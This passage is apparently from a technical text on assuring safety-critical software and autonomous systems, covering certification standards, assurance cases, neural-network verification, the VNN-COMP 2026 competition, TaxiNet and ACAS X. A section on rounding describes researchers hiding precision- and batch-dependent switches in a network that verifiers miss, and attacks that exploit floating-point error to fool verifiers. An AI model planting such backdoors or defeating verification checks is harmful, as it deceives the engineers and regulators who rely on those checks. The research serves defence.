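The worst value of *q* is low enough that a faulty program could plausibly have succeeded on every demand so far, but high enough that it could well fail soon. If a faulty program failed on every demand, a single success would prove that the program had no fault, and a fault that almost never caused a failure would hardly matter. For *p* = 0.9, 1,000 past successes and 1,000 demands to come, the worst fault causes a failure about once in 1,400 demands.

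Their formula gives these minimum chances of surviving the demands to come:

| Future demands compared with past successes | If *p* = 0.5 | If *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as many | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Equally many | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| Ten times as many | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| A hundred times as many | 51.6% | 90.5% |

A starting belief that all failure rates are equally plausible gives a program that has run without failure only a 50% chance of doing so for as long again. Assigning even a 50% probability, *p*, that the program is fault-free raises this chance to 82.8%. The gain is large for short-term predictions, but long-term predictions depend entirely on *p*, which the method takes as given.

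Assessors can rarely use the same worst-case reasoning to estimate *p* from tests. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) report in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that its results are often too pessimistic to be useful. In the worst case, even an endless series of successful tests does not increase confidence that a program is fault-free, because a program with a tiny failure rate would pass the same tests.

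They propose a weaker claim, that the program fails with probability at most *ε*. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. If it fails on at most one in 10,000, it has a 99% chance of never failing in that time. The bound for two channels becomes *ε*(1 − *b*) + *ab*, where *b* is now the probability that B misses the weaker standard. With *a* = 1/1,000 and *b* = 1/100, an *ε* of 1/10,000 gives 11 in 100,000. Assessors would need an *ε* of about one in a million to bring the bound down to 1.1 in 100,000, and tests alone would take about three million failure-free trials to support that value at 95% confidence.

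### What certifiers accept

Certifiers seldom ask for these probabilities. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) define certification as an independent body's check that a system complies with regulations, and call it a legal rather than a scientific assessment. Developers usually show compliance by following a standard.

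Aircraft software is judged against the objectives of DO-178C. Its 2011 formal-methods supplement, DO-333, sets out when a proof can replace some of the reviews and tests. The developers must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify the soundness of their method and defend each assumption. They can then prove that the code meets its detailed requirements instead of testing it against them. If the proof concerns the source code, they also need evidence that the compiler preserves what they proved.

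When proofs replace tests, developers lose the coverage figures those tests would have provided, so they must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended. Some testing on the real computer is still required. DO-333 treats proof and testing as interchangeable for some objectives but not others, and it assigns no number to either.

Automated driving has no equivalent list of objectives for the whole vehicle. The 2022 standard ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken, for example when a camera works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. Developers who follow it aim to reduce both the situations they know to be dangerous and those whose danger they have not yet discovered. Analysis and directed tests help with the known dangers. To find unknown ones, developers need varied driving and simulation, and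 they have to set and justify their own criteria for when to stop testing.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for driverless vehicles and similar products, requires an assurance case that addresses the many hazards and weaknesses listed in the standard. It also requires independent assessment and continued monitoring in service. It prescribes no particular proof, number of test miles or pass mark, so developers can choose the evidence that suits their design, but the developer and the assessor must decide what is sufficient.

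There is still no finished standard for machine learning in aircraft. DO-178C expects developers to trace code to individual requirements, which they cannot do with the millions of numbers in a neural network. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are jointly writing a new standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) describes the development process that is to form the core of the new standard.

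EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

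The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is preparing its own rules. It published a first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March, but had not responded to them by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, with requirements for particular areas of aviation, is still to come.

### Building and attacking an assurance case

An assurance case lets engineers use a proof and a test record in one argument without first turning both into the same kind of number. It starts from a claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. For the Simplex vehicle, the top claim might be that it can safely carry visitors around a hospital's grounds. The argument could rest on four claims:

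- The simple controller always stops the vehicle before a stationary obstacle, provided the brakes and sensors work as assumed. The evidence is the proof.
- The brakes always slow the vehicle by at least 5 m/s every second. The evidence is measurements with worn tyres and on wet roads.
- The radar detects obstacles early enough, with a stated probability. The evidence is random trials that follow the operational profile.
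- Stopping for obstacles is enough to keep people safe on this site. The evidence is a study of the hazards there and supervised trial runs.

Each assumption of the proof becomes a claim that needs its own evidence, which test results can supply. For example, a proof that relies on an assumption about the brakes supports very little if nobody has measured them.

A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, the brake tests may all have taken place in summer, or the radar trials may have used only adults, although children also visit the hospital. Even if all four claims are true, a cyclist could ride into the side of the moving vehicle. The engineers can respond to a defeater by providing new evidence, changing the design or narrowing the top claim, for instance by keeping the vehicle off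 the road in frost. They record any defeater they cannot answer as a doubt in the case.

Adding the doubts also helps an assessor judge the whole case. If the assessor is 95% confident of each of the four claims and the argument needs all of them, the combined doubt could be as high as 20%. A long case with many well-supported claims can therefore deserve less confidence than a short one.

People who write a case usually want the system approved, so they tend to collect evidence in its favour. In 2006 a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and was lost, killing all 14 people on board. The British inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many of the people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades. An independent reviewer has less reason to share such an assumption, but can only challenge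 what the engineers disclose or what the reviewer thinks to ask about.

Researchers still disagree about how to combine the evidence. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report on a 2024 workshop of specialists in formal methods and robotics. They consider it an open question whether results from different techniques deserve different levels of confidence, and whether anyone can calculate an overall figure. They also ask how engineers can be sure that two techniques are checking the same property. This problem arose in the handover study with the word "ready".

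One of the workshop's examples was a robot arm that has to grasp debris in space. Engineers wrote 20 requirements in a formal language, proved some properties before running the system and monitored others during runs. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. But requirements that appeared satisfied in simulation failed on the physical hardware because of its limits. No accepted rule determines how much these failures should reduce confidence in the other evidence from the proofs, simulations and trials.

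Farrell and colleagues also think existing standards are poorly suited to systems that learn, adapt and operate in open environments. Their roadmap places shared templates for evidence within the next ten years, reusable patterns for assurance cases in ten to twenty years, and broad acceptance by regulators in more than twenty. Until then, assessors who receive a proof, a simulation and a test record for such a system will have to use their own judgement about how much weight to give each, and defend it.

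## What can be proved about neural networks?

A car's vision network has the same problem as the lift camera, because no formula separates pictures of pedestrians from other pictures. Anyone who wants to prove something about the network has to choose a different property, one they can state in terms of pixels.

### Robustness as a substitute

The usual choice is robustness, which means that small changes to a given picture do not change the network's answer. A classifier calculates a score for each class of object and outputs the class with the highest score. Let *x*\* be a picture, *y* the class that the network assigns to it, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) the score of class *i* for a picture *x*. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the verification problem as proving that

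*f*_y(*x*) − *f*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ 0

for every class *i* and every picture *x* within a distance *ε* of *x*\*. Often the distance is the largest change in any single pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1 with 256 levels, *ε* = 1/255 lets each value rise or fall by one level. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so one proof covers 3³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with 1,466 digits.

The proof does not show that the answer is right. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, the proof shows that it makes the same mistake on every neighbouring picture. The proof also covers only the neighbours of pictures that engineers already have. When a pedestrian in a dark coat takes half a step in front of a pale wall, some pixel values change by 100 levels or more, which puts the new picture far outside the proved region.

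Engineers can specify more useful properties when a network's inputs are a few physical measurements, as with the networks that stand in for the tables of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. One kind of property requires the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the readings are within given ranges.

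### Interval bounds, splitting and straight lines

Each neuron in a typical network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Consider a network with two such neurons and one input *x* between −1 and 1, which computes

max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

Suppose that the output must never exceed 1. The simplest check is to calculate the lowest and highest value of each neuron in turn. Both neurons have values between 0 and 1, so these interval bounds show only that the output is at most 2, which is not enough to prove the requirement. The output could reach 2 only if *x* were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the bounds do not account for both neurons receiving the same *x*.

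A verifier can fix this by splitting the inputs at *x* = 0. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the total is at most 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the total is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds.

Suppose a network treats each of its 20 inputs this way and adds the results. The true maximum is 20, but the interval bounds give 40. Splitting one input at zero lowers the bound in each half by only 1, so a verifier has to split all 20 inputs, which produces 2²⁰ cases, or just over a million. Each further input doubles the number of cases. Splitting by neuron has the same problem, since each neuron can be on or off and 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

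No known method avoids this growth for every network. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known. One set of problems in the competition shows this connection by encoding logic puzzles as networks.

Modern tools postpone splitting by using better bounds. Between −1 and 1, max(0, *x*) never rises above the straight line (1 + *x*)/2, and max(0, −*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines gives

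(1 + *x*)/2 + (1 − *x*)/2 = 1.

The *x* cancels, so the lines prove the limit without splitting. For the network with 20 inputs, they prove the limit of 20 in a single pass.

A tool can often choose among several lines. For the lower bound, max(0, *x*) is at least *αx* and max(0, −*x*) is at least −*βx*, for any slopes *α* and *β* between 0 and 1. If *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, the sum is at least *x*, which could be as low as −1. If *α* = *β*, the terms cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum. α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led by the University of Illinois, adjusts such slopes step by step to make the bounds as tight as it can.

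If the bounds still do not settle the question, the tool uses a method called branch and bound. It picks a neuron and considers the cases where it is on and off separately. It adds this information to the bounds for each case, and drops a case as soon as its bounds meet the requirement. Neurons that the bounds already show to be always on or always off need no splitting, and a graphics processor can work on many cases at once. How well this works depends on how the network is built as well as what it computes. For example, a program called Relusplitter makes networks harder to verify without changing their outputs, by adding uncertainty about which neurons are on.

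### The 2026 verification competition

Eleven teams submitted tools to the 2026 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP. There were eight in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. The networks had from about 100 to 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each problem combined a network, a property and a time limit, often of about 100 seconds. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

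α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, whose developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The winner's results in six groups show how much the difficulty varies:

| Task | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
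| Classifying large photographs with one or more altered pixels | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Recognising objects after a tiny camera movement | 466,000–7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| Classifying small pictures into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Classifying small pictures with vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |

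The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. The transformers are tiny, but they contain more complicated operations than the largest network, and the people who proposed them had removed the easy problems. The properties are also modest. In the third group, for example, a typical camera movement is a hundredth of a millimetre.

The 94% figure covers problems chosen by the organisers and participants, so it doesn't measure how often a proof is possible for ordinary pictures. Results for one image classifier come closer to measuring this. Its developer trained it to be easy to verify, and it labels 83.5% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the 10,000, α,β-CROWN could also prove that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 leaves the correct answer unchanged. For another 6.6%, it reached no result within 1,000 seconds. A classifier of the same design, trained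 for changes of up to 8/255, was right on 57.2% and provably robust on 35.5%. Each proof is deductive, but we rely on induction when we expect proofs to succeed for a similar share of new pictures.

Eight of the 13 tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, and its developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. NeuralSAT did so 94 times, nnenum 58 times, and Vibecheck never. α,β-CROWN did so once, in a group that includes deliberately hidden counterexamples.

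Other errors may have gone unnoticed, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entry, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound, yet 204 of them earned full marks and the tool had only two wrong answers. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner proved 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. It had ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the transformer group contains few known counterexamples that could expose a mistake.

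Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that others can check. A small proof checker could then verify each claim, as the kernels of proof assistants do.

### Randomised smoothing

Another way to get a guarantee is to change how the network is used. In randomised smoothing, a computer makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel value. It runs the network on each copy and outputs the most common answer.

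Let *p* be the probability that the network gives this answer for a noisy copy. A small change to the original picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and *p* cannot fall far. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight version of this guarantee. In its simplest form, if *p* is more than ½, the most probable answer stays the same for every change smaller than

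*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is a number of standard deviations above the mean of a bell curve, and a value drawn from that curve falls below this point with probability *p*. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the pixel values.

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it by sampling. Suppose *σ* = 0.5 and the network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies as "pedestrian". By the rule for tests without failures, *p* is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, which gives *R* ≈ 1.37. With 10,000 copies, all classified the same way, *R* would rise only to about 1.72. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, so neither guarantee covers it.

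The formula for *R* is a theorem, but the value of *p* in it is estimated by induction. This induction is unusually reliable because the computer generates the noise, so the trials are independent and follow exactly the distribution in the theorem. Road tests only approximate the operational profile. The 95% confidence level applies to each picture separately, so anyone who certifies thousands of pictures needs a stricter one.

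Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% for changes smaller than 0.5, and at the time no other method of certification had proved feasible on ImageNet. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a vehicle would have to run the network many times for each picture. The guarantee also doesn't show that the answer is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to find regions in which a smoothed classifier provably gives the same wrong answer. With bell-curve noise of equal strength in every pixel, the method certifies only ball-shaped regions. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify other shapes.

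### Rounding and deployment

Most proofs about networks concern exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. The order of operations therefore matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of pictures the computer handles at once. On some systems, it varies from run to run.

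Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point errors. They found inputs for which an existing network was not robust, although a verifier had reported that it was. They also constructed networks for which a second verifier gave wrong results.

Szász and colleagues hid a switch in a network that recognises handwritten digits. A few extra neurons compute sums like the one above, and the result determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong answers. One version was right on 98.11% of test pictures in 64-bit arithmetic and on 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, was right on 0.11% when it handled one picture at a time and on 98.11% when it handled ten at a time. The researchers tried eight verifiers in ten configurations.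 All ten configurations missed the switch that responds to precision. Of the three switches that respond to the order of operations, all ten found the easiest and missed the hardest.

These networks were sabotaged, so the results do not show how often rounding invalidates a proof about a network that has not been tampered with. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that ordinary numerical differences are large enough to invalidate many verifiers' proofs. An accuracy test on the computer that will run the network would immediately reveal a fall from 98% to 0.11%, but it could easily miss a switch that affects only a few pictures.

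Researchers are trying several remedies:

- Szász and colleagues point out that bounds remain sound if the computer always uses the same order of operations and the verifier follows that order, precision and rounding exactly.
- Some researchers verify the network as a program, usually in C, so that the proof covers the arithmetic the computer performs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also aims to certify networks as they run in rounded arithmetic.
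- *TAO* (2025) accepts small differences between computers. It sets the tolerance for each operation by combining proved limits on rounding with measured errors. Its survey of other work notes that removing the differences altogether makes networks slower and takes considerable engineering effort.

The competition's organisers had to deal with rounding too. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to break the specification without any tolerance to overturn another tool's proof.

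### TaxiNet

Even a perfect robustness proof would not show that an aircraft stays on the taxiway. Boeing's experimental guidance system uses a network called TaxiNet, which estimates from a camera picture how far the aircraft is from the centre line and in which direction it is heading. A controller then steers according to these estimates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, made no attempt to specify what a taxiway looks like. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates, based on 11,108 labelled pictures. The part for the heading was:

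| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 pictures) | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight (7,035 pictures) | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right (1,972 pictures) | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They combined this table, a similar one for the aircraft's position, the controller's rules, and a simple model of the aircraft with five positions and three headings. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculated the chance that the aircraft would move more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

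The published probabilities allow a short version of the calculation. Suppose that the aircraft starts on the centre line and heads straight. Errors in the estimates make the controller turn right with a probability of 26.6%, mostly because the network reports that the aircraft is heading left. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and heading right. The chance that further errors cause another right turn, which takes it past 35 degrees in this model, is 3.7%. The probability of both is

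0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1% after only two decisions. Starting with a left turn adds almost nothing. PRISM covers every such sequence, and took less than a tenth of a second for one of these questions with a limit of 30 steps.

The step from the table to the 1% is a proof about the model. The table rests on inductive evidence, and so does the belief that it will describe future pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume a representative set of pictures and conditions that do not change. To allow for sampling error, they calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but two hours of computing was enough for only up to four steps. The intervals leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never reported "right" when the aircraft was heading left, but with 2,101 pictures the true rate of that error could still be as high as 0.14%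 at 95% confidence.

The model also treats each error as independent, although successive pictures of the same taxiway look alike. If low sun misleads the network once, it may well do so again a moment later. This matters for the runtime monitor that the researchers added, which rejects a picture when the network's internal activity resembles its activity during earlier mistakes. The monitor accepted 82.1% of the pictures, and the share of correct headings was 76% among these, compared with 70% among all pictures. The system takes another picture after each rejection and gives up after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, ten in a row would occur about three times in 100 million, but a dirty lens could cause all ten.

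Lighting can change the table itself. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) compares TaxiNet's errors in bright and dark conditions. For an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight, the network was right on 964 bright pictures and reported one particular wrong heading on 44. In the dark, it was right on 499 and reported the same wrong heading on 621. A safety probability calculated from the bright pictures would therefore not apply in the dark, even if the model checker's calculation was correct.

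Researchers have since tried to make such models more cautious or more detailed. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) replaces measured detection rates with pessimistic limits from confidence intervals. It proves that the calculated risk is conservative with high probability if the models of the controller and the vehicle are also conservative, and it tests the method on an automatic emergency braking system. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps the vision network and replaces the camera with a learned model that generates pictures. Verifiers can then analyse the network's response to those pictures, but the proof applies to a real camera only if the pictures are realistic. To check this, the paper compares the network's estimates from generated pictures with its estimates from held-out pictures, for both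 aircraft taxiing and emergency braking.

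## What happened when an aircraft collision-avoidance system was both proved and tested?

The taxiing study combined a proof and measurements in one small model. Work on ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions, was much larger in scale. Its designers used optimization to compute the advice, and compared the result with an older system in millions of simulated encounters. Some other researchers searched the simulations for likely collisions. Others proved conditions under which the advice is safe, then looked for entries in the system's table of advice that violated them.

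The older system, TCAS, became compulsory in the United States after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. It projects both aircraft's paths as straight lines and chooses its advice using many hand-written rules. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain that pilots do not always behave as these rules assume. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS told one aircraft to climb and another to descend. The pilot told to climb descended instead, as an air traffic controller had instructed. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the other pilot, and the aircraft collided.

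### Advice from a Markov decision process

The designers of ACAS X replaced most of the rules with a table of scores, which they calculated from a Markov decision process. This is a model of repeated decisions whose results depend partly on chance. It has four parts:

- The states describe the aircraft's relative height, their climb rates, the time until they pass each other and any advice already in force.
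- The actions are to stay silent or to issue advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".
- The probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, because pilots and aircraft respond in different ways.
- The costs are large for a near mid-air collision and small for an alert, with further costs for strengthening or reversing earlier advice.

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The best policy has the lowest expected total cost, and dynamic programming finds it by working backwards from the moment the aircraft pass.

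A toy version shows how. Suppose that heights come in steps, that passing at the same height costs 1,000, and that each second of advice costs 100. Without advice, the relative height stays the same with probability ½ and moves one step up or down with probability ¼ each. "Climb" raises the aircraft by one step with probability 0.8 and otherwise has no effect. One second before the aircraft pass, the expected costs are:

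| Height of the equipped aircraft | Silence | "Climb" |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the other aircraft | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 100 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 300 |
| One step above | 0.25 × 1,000 = 250 | 100 |

The lowest costs are therefore 300 at the same height and 100 one step above. One step below, the lowest cost is also 100, with "descend" as the best advice. Two seconds before the aircraft pass, at the same height, these results give

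silence: 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 100 = 200,

"climb": 100 + 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = 240.

The best policy is to wait a second and see which way the aircraft drift. The optimised logic of ACAS X also sometimes waits when the aircraft are at nearly the same height. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

The real model may need as many as 10 million states, and the possible paths through it outnumber the particles in the universe. Dynamic programming avoids listing them because each step uses only the results for the following second. In 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, the system estimates the current state once a second and looks up the advice with the lowest expected cost.

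### What the optimum leaves open

If the penalty for each second of advice in the toy version is 10 instead of 100, the penalty two seconds before the aircraft pass is 110 for silence and 60 for "climb". The best policy is then to alert at once, and the chance of a near collision falls from 10% to 4%. Both policies are optimal for their own penalties, but the one with the higher penalty for alerts is more dangerous. The designers of ACAS X had a reason to set a high penalty, since more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations and disturb pilots and controllers unnecessarily.

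The optimal policy also depends on assumptions about how pilots behave. In a simplified version of ACAS X, pilots always take five seconds to respond, so the optimal policy never starts an alert in the last five seconds. A pilot who could react in two seconds would then get no warning. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that optimised advice can be less safe when pilots do not respond as assumed. The full model therefore covers a wide range of delays.

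*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of adjustments to the costs over fifteen months. The first table reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the cost of the first reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite.

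### The comparison with TCAS

The team accepted or rejected each table by a sufficiency criterion, which required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. For safety the measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. To estimate it, the team simulated millions of encounters from a statistical model of nine months of American radar records. Both systems faced the same encounters, with the same models of sensor noise and pilot response:

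| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions that the system failed to prevent | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Near collisions that the system caused | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Published risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% |

In a set of encounters that would lead to 10,000 near collisions if no aircraft had a warning system, about 360 would occur with TCAS and 148 with ACAS X, or 59% fewer. But in about 81 of the 148, the aircraft would have passed safely if ACAS X had not issued an alert.

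To measure how much the alerts disturb pilots, the team replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. ACAS X issued 28% fewer alerts than TCAS that required a climb or descent, and fewer than half as many reversals. It strengthened its advice 6% more often, which missed the criterion for that measure. Holland and colleagues attribute this to ACAS X starting with mild advice. An earlier version also issued 38% more alerts than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, which the designers had not modelled. They later optimised a separate table for those approaches.

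The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted a new system partly because satellite navigation would let aircraft fly closer together. The radar records describe past traffic, so they cannot show how pilots will fly in those conditions. Developers have since run billions of hours of virtual test flights, according to a web page hosted by MGHPCC, a computing centre in Massachusetts, but the encounter model limits how realistic those flights can be.

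The FAA planned a first flight test for August 2013, in which test aircraft would fly twelve scripted scenarios. Such flights can show whether the equipment works and whether crews find the alerts acceptable. But even twelve successes would show only that fewer than 22% of such encounters fail, at 95% confidence, so evidence about collision risk had to come from simulation.

### Searching for the likeliest collisions

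Most random simulations end safely, so they provide little information about how the system fails. Adaptive stress testing is a form of falsification in which a program learns by trial and error to find the most probable failure.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how adaptive stress testing was used with the ACAS X simulator, which contains models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. At each step, the search program picks the seed from which the simulator generates its random numbers. The program's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the resulting step, and a run without a near collision receives a reward of negative infinity. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the highest total reward is the most likely path to a near collision.

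Suppose one such path consists of ten steps with a probability of 0.5 each. Another has nine steps with a probability of 0.9 each and one pilot error with a probability of 0.001. Their log probabilities add up to −6.9 and −7.9, so the program ranks the first path higher, as it is about 2.5 times as likely. Developers can learn more from a likelier collision than from one that requires a bizarre combination of errors.

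Members of the validation team applied the method to several ACAS X prototypes, in encounters involving two or three aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) also describes a differential version, which compares ACAS X with TCAS to find encounters in which the new system fails and the old one does not. The risk ratio can hide these failures because it combines all encounters, so a large improvement in most of them outweighs a new fault in a few. The team gave its results to the developers, who could study each failure in detail. They still needed random simulation to estimate how often ACAS X fails overall.

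### Proving when advice is safe

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues extended a proof they had first published in 2015. They built their own model of an encounter between aircraft, whereas an earlier analysis by other researchers had applied model checking to a version of the designers' decision process and so inherited many of its assumptions.

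For each piece of advice, Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which no near collision can follow if the pilot obeys. They assumed that:

- the other aircraft, or intruder, never changes its vertical speed, and both aircraft fly straight when seen from above;
- the pilot begins to obey within a stated delay, usually five seconds;
- the pilot then accelerates up or down by at least a stated amount, usually a quarter of gravity, until the aircraft reaches the advised rate.

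Let *v* be the aircraft's climb rate, *u* the advised rate and *a* the minimum acceleration. In the *t* seconds after the pilot responds, the aircraft climbs at least

*vt* + ½*at*² while it is still accelerating, and *ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/(2*a*) after that.

This gives the lowest path that an obedient pilot can fly. The intruder is safe if it always stays more than 100 feet below this path or more than 500 feet away horizontally.

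Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and will come within 500 feet of each other in ten seconds. ACAS X advises one of them to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second every second, the aircraft loses at most 39 feet of climb while reaching that rate. If the pilot responds at once, the aircraft climbs at least 250 − 39 = 211 feet in the ten seconds, and the advice is safe. If the pilot flies level for another five seconds first, the aircraft may climb only 125 − 39 = 86 feet, and the advice has come too late.

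The researchers used a theorem prover to check the safe regions for all values of the speeds, delays and accelerations, so they can reuse the regions for new versions of ACAS X. They then compared the regions with the tables of a development version called run 13. The tables combine 45 relative heights, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 33 kinds of previous advice, 101 distances, 187 relative speeds and 37 angles, for a total of more than 648 billion states. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

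The researchers counted a state as a conflict if the table's advice failed the proved condition but other advice met it. They found roughly 15 billion conflicts in a first comparison, which was limited to about 196 billion states with no earlier advice in force. They turned many of these conflicts into test encounters for the full system, and it often resolved them by correcting its advice later. The proved condition was stricter than the design required, because advice had to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever.

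The researchers therefore proved a second condition, which accepts advice as long as some later correction can still prevent a near collision. This time they found between 32 million and 899 million conflicts (at most 0.14% of the states), depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Not every conflict is dangerous, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

The comparison covers only the states listed in the tables, although ACAS X interpolates between them, and it assumes perfect knowledge of where both aircraft are. Only the safe regions were proved correct, and Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the tables rather than a verification.

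### Two of the conflicts

In one conflict, the aircraft were 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they would pass after 20 seconds. The equipped aircraft was climbing at 33 feet per second. The intruder was 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second. If neither pilot had done anything, the equipped aircraft would have climbed 660 feet and the intruder would have descended 500 feet, leaving the equipped aircraft 560 feet above the intruder.

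ACAS X advised the pilot not to climb. A pilot who obeyed at once would have climbed another 68 feet while levelling off and passed 32 feet below the intruder. Unless ACAS X corrected its advice in time, the advice would have caused a near collision. The system's developers found the same fault independently by simulation and were correcting it in a later version.

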